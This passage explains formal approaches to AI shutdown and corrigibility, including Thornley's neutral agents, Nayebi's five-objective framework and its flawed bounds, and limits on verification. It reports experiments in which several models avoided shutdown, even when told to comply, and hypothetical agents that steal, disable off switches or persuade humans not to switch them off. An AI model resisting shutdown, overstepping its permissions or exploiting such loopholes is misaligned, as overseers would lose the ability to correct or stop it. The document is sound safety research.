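| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 0 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Later shutdown | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |
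| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths.

Thornley also derives a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each length and ignores how likely each length is. News that changes only these probabilities can't affect the agent's choices, so for such news it satisfies the condition on coming shutdowns with ε = 0. This agent acts as if it can't influence when shutdown happens, whereas a utility-indifferent agent acts as if shutdown will never happen. The designer can therefore still make it avoid long projects that shutdown would probably interrupt.

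The proof assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but describes an exception in which an agent builds a factory on top of its only off switch because that is the best site. The proof's reasoning also implies that a neutral agent won't give anything up to repair a broken switch merely to make shutdown possible. The designer would have to make the agent value the repair for its own sake.

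Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or $2 by theft. Theft raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and early shutdown forfeits a further $100. The agent steals because theft earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. Thorstad objects more generally that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, which may not be justified without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

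### An agent that ignores the button

An agent that never reacts to news of a shutdown and keeps working after someone presses the button satisfies the privacy-style condition with ε = 0. So does an agent that disables every off switch on its first day, whether or not anyone plans to use one.

Corrigibility therefore needs a second clause that requires a response to the signal:

Pr[the agent stops within t seconds of the signal] ≥ 1 − β

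An upper limit on influence cannot require an agent to respond to a shutdown signal, because a program whose behaviour never changes satisfies every such limit. If an agent stops 99% of the time after a signal and 1% of the time without one, the probabilities differ by a factor of 99, so with δ = 0 its ε with respect to the signal is at least ln 99, or about 4.6. The designer has to ensure that a coming shutdown has very little influence on the agent before the signal, and that the signal itself has a large influence.

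Testers can estimate β directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of agents. In an earlier experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88–95% of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 did so in only 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance.

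Post-processing doesn't preserve the second clause, since someone can run the agent inside a program that restarts it. Failures also accumulate across agents. If each of 100 agents independently ignores the signal 1% of the time, they all stop only 37% of the time.

### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards the required behaviour directly. An assistant has five objectives, in order of priority:

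1. **Deference:** it scores 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** it loses points if its action changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** it scores 1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** it loses points for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, which is a sign of irreversible effects.
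5. **Usefulness:** it scores between −B and B for the task itself.

The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain in usefulness can make up for a failure of deference, truthfulness or caution.

The first theorem covers a single round of a more general off-switch game, in which the human and the assistant may have different information. Every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes side effects. Subject to that, it maximizes usefulness. The proof replaces each forbidden choice with a permitted one and shows that the total rises. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting, for example, gains at least

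Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

which the gaps make positive. Unlike the robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this assistant defers even if it is certain of its plan and the human is unreliable.

But the theorem proves only that the assistant waits. The second clause is an assumption, because the rules of the game turn the assistant off whenever the human chooses "off". The assistant may also choose whichever true, low-impact message leads to the most useful outcome. If its measure of usefulness is wrong, it may choose true facts that persuade the human not to switch it off.

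### Errors in the learned objectives

In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate these scores. Nayebi allows for two kinds of error: ε_model is the largest error in the estimated total, and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's behaviour falls short of the best possible total. The probability of acting without approval, lying or causing avoidable side effects is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

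where Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the corresponding margins for truthfulness and caution. With weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, B = 1 and the largest possible margin for caution, the three margins are 28, 28 and 8. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 1%.

An error that small is hard to guarantee. Because the weight on deference is 40, an error of 0.00025 in that score reaches the limit on ε_model. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared, but the theorem requires the total to be accurate for every possible history. A learned score can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare situation, and maximizing the score can lead an assistant into such situations.

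### Many rounds

In the multi-round theorem, the assistant values each round at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1. If p is the bound on the probability of failure in the first round, the bound over T rounds is

p · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1))

The bound grows because ε_ctrl limits the total error as valued from the first round. A mistake in a late round barely affects that total, so the assumption allows late mistakes to be frequent. If p is one in a million and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.04% for three rounds, 17% for five, and over 100% for six. If the assistant's behaviour were nearly optimal when measured from each round onward, the bound would grow only in proportion to T.

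The sum grows more slowly when γ is close to 1, but the proof doesn't cover such patient assistants. It needs the immediate gain from behaving correctly to outweigh anything the assistant could lose later, which means that each margin must exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

Suitable weights exist only if γ is below 1/9, not up to 1/3 as Nayebi says. The margin for caution is at most α₄, while the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping them equally in every round also shrinks the immediate gain, so the proof still doesn't cover γ = 1/2.

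This restriction matters because a reward for deference can give the assistant a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose that waiting now would lead to shutdown, that the human would approve every later proposal, and that the assistant earns nothing once it is off. Counting only the deference score, waiting earns 1. Acting without approval earns −1 now and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of about 8 over a long run at γ = 0.9.

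The theorem's guarantee of net benefit to people also never applies in practice. If there is any error, it requires the expected usefulness in every safe round to be greater than B, the maximum possible.

### What a verifier can decide

Someone might hack an agent and replace its objectives, so Nayebi also asks whether a verifier could check an arbitrary agent. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if that program eventually halts. A verifier that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents.

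Nayebi proposes an exception for a fixed number of steps, H. Nayebi claims that a verifier can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, while differentially private noise protects the agent's data. In the proof, the verifier runs the agent many times, adds noise to each result and declares the agent safe if the average is below a quarter. But an agent that violates corrigibility in a tenth of its runs would usually pass this test.

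A fixed horizon makes the exact question decidable, because a program could try every sequence of random choices the agent might make. But 1,000 coin flips have about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences, which is too many to try. Sampling is feasible but gives only a statistical limit on the failure rate, like the one for a self-driving car after a million miles without a failure.

By the seven features of differential privacy, the framework does as follows:

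| Feature | Nayebi's framework |
|---|---|
| What the guarantee describes | An assistant's policy in a formal game |
| Baseline | Doing nothing, for side effects; otherwise none |
| Worst case | Every history, if the learned scores are accurate on all of them |
| Graded parameter | A bound on the probability of failure |
| Composition | Grows exponentially with the number of rounds; no separate bound for many agents |
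| Post-processing | No; a hacker can replace the objectives |
| Outside audit | Can find violations but not rule them out |

Nayebi assumes that any agents the assistant creates inherit the five objectives, so the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues is met by assumption. If each agent had its own bound on failure, the combined bound would at best be the sum of the individual bounds. A thousand agents with a bound of 0.1% each would together have no meaningful guarantee. The framework also depends on a model of how people and the world respond, as world-model guarantees do.

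### A requirement in prose

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct gives a similar ranking in words. It puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

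A formal version of the rule that a model must accept shutdown would define a shutdown signal and state how quickly, and with what probability, the model must stop after receiving it. It would also limit how much the model's behaviour may change when it learns that a shutdown is coming, and specify whether these numbers apply to one model or to all the agents it starts. An auditor who measured a failure rate above the permitted one could then show that the model had broken the rule, without arguing about what "accept" means.
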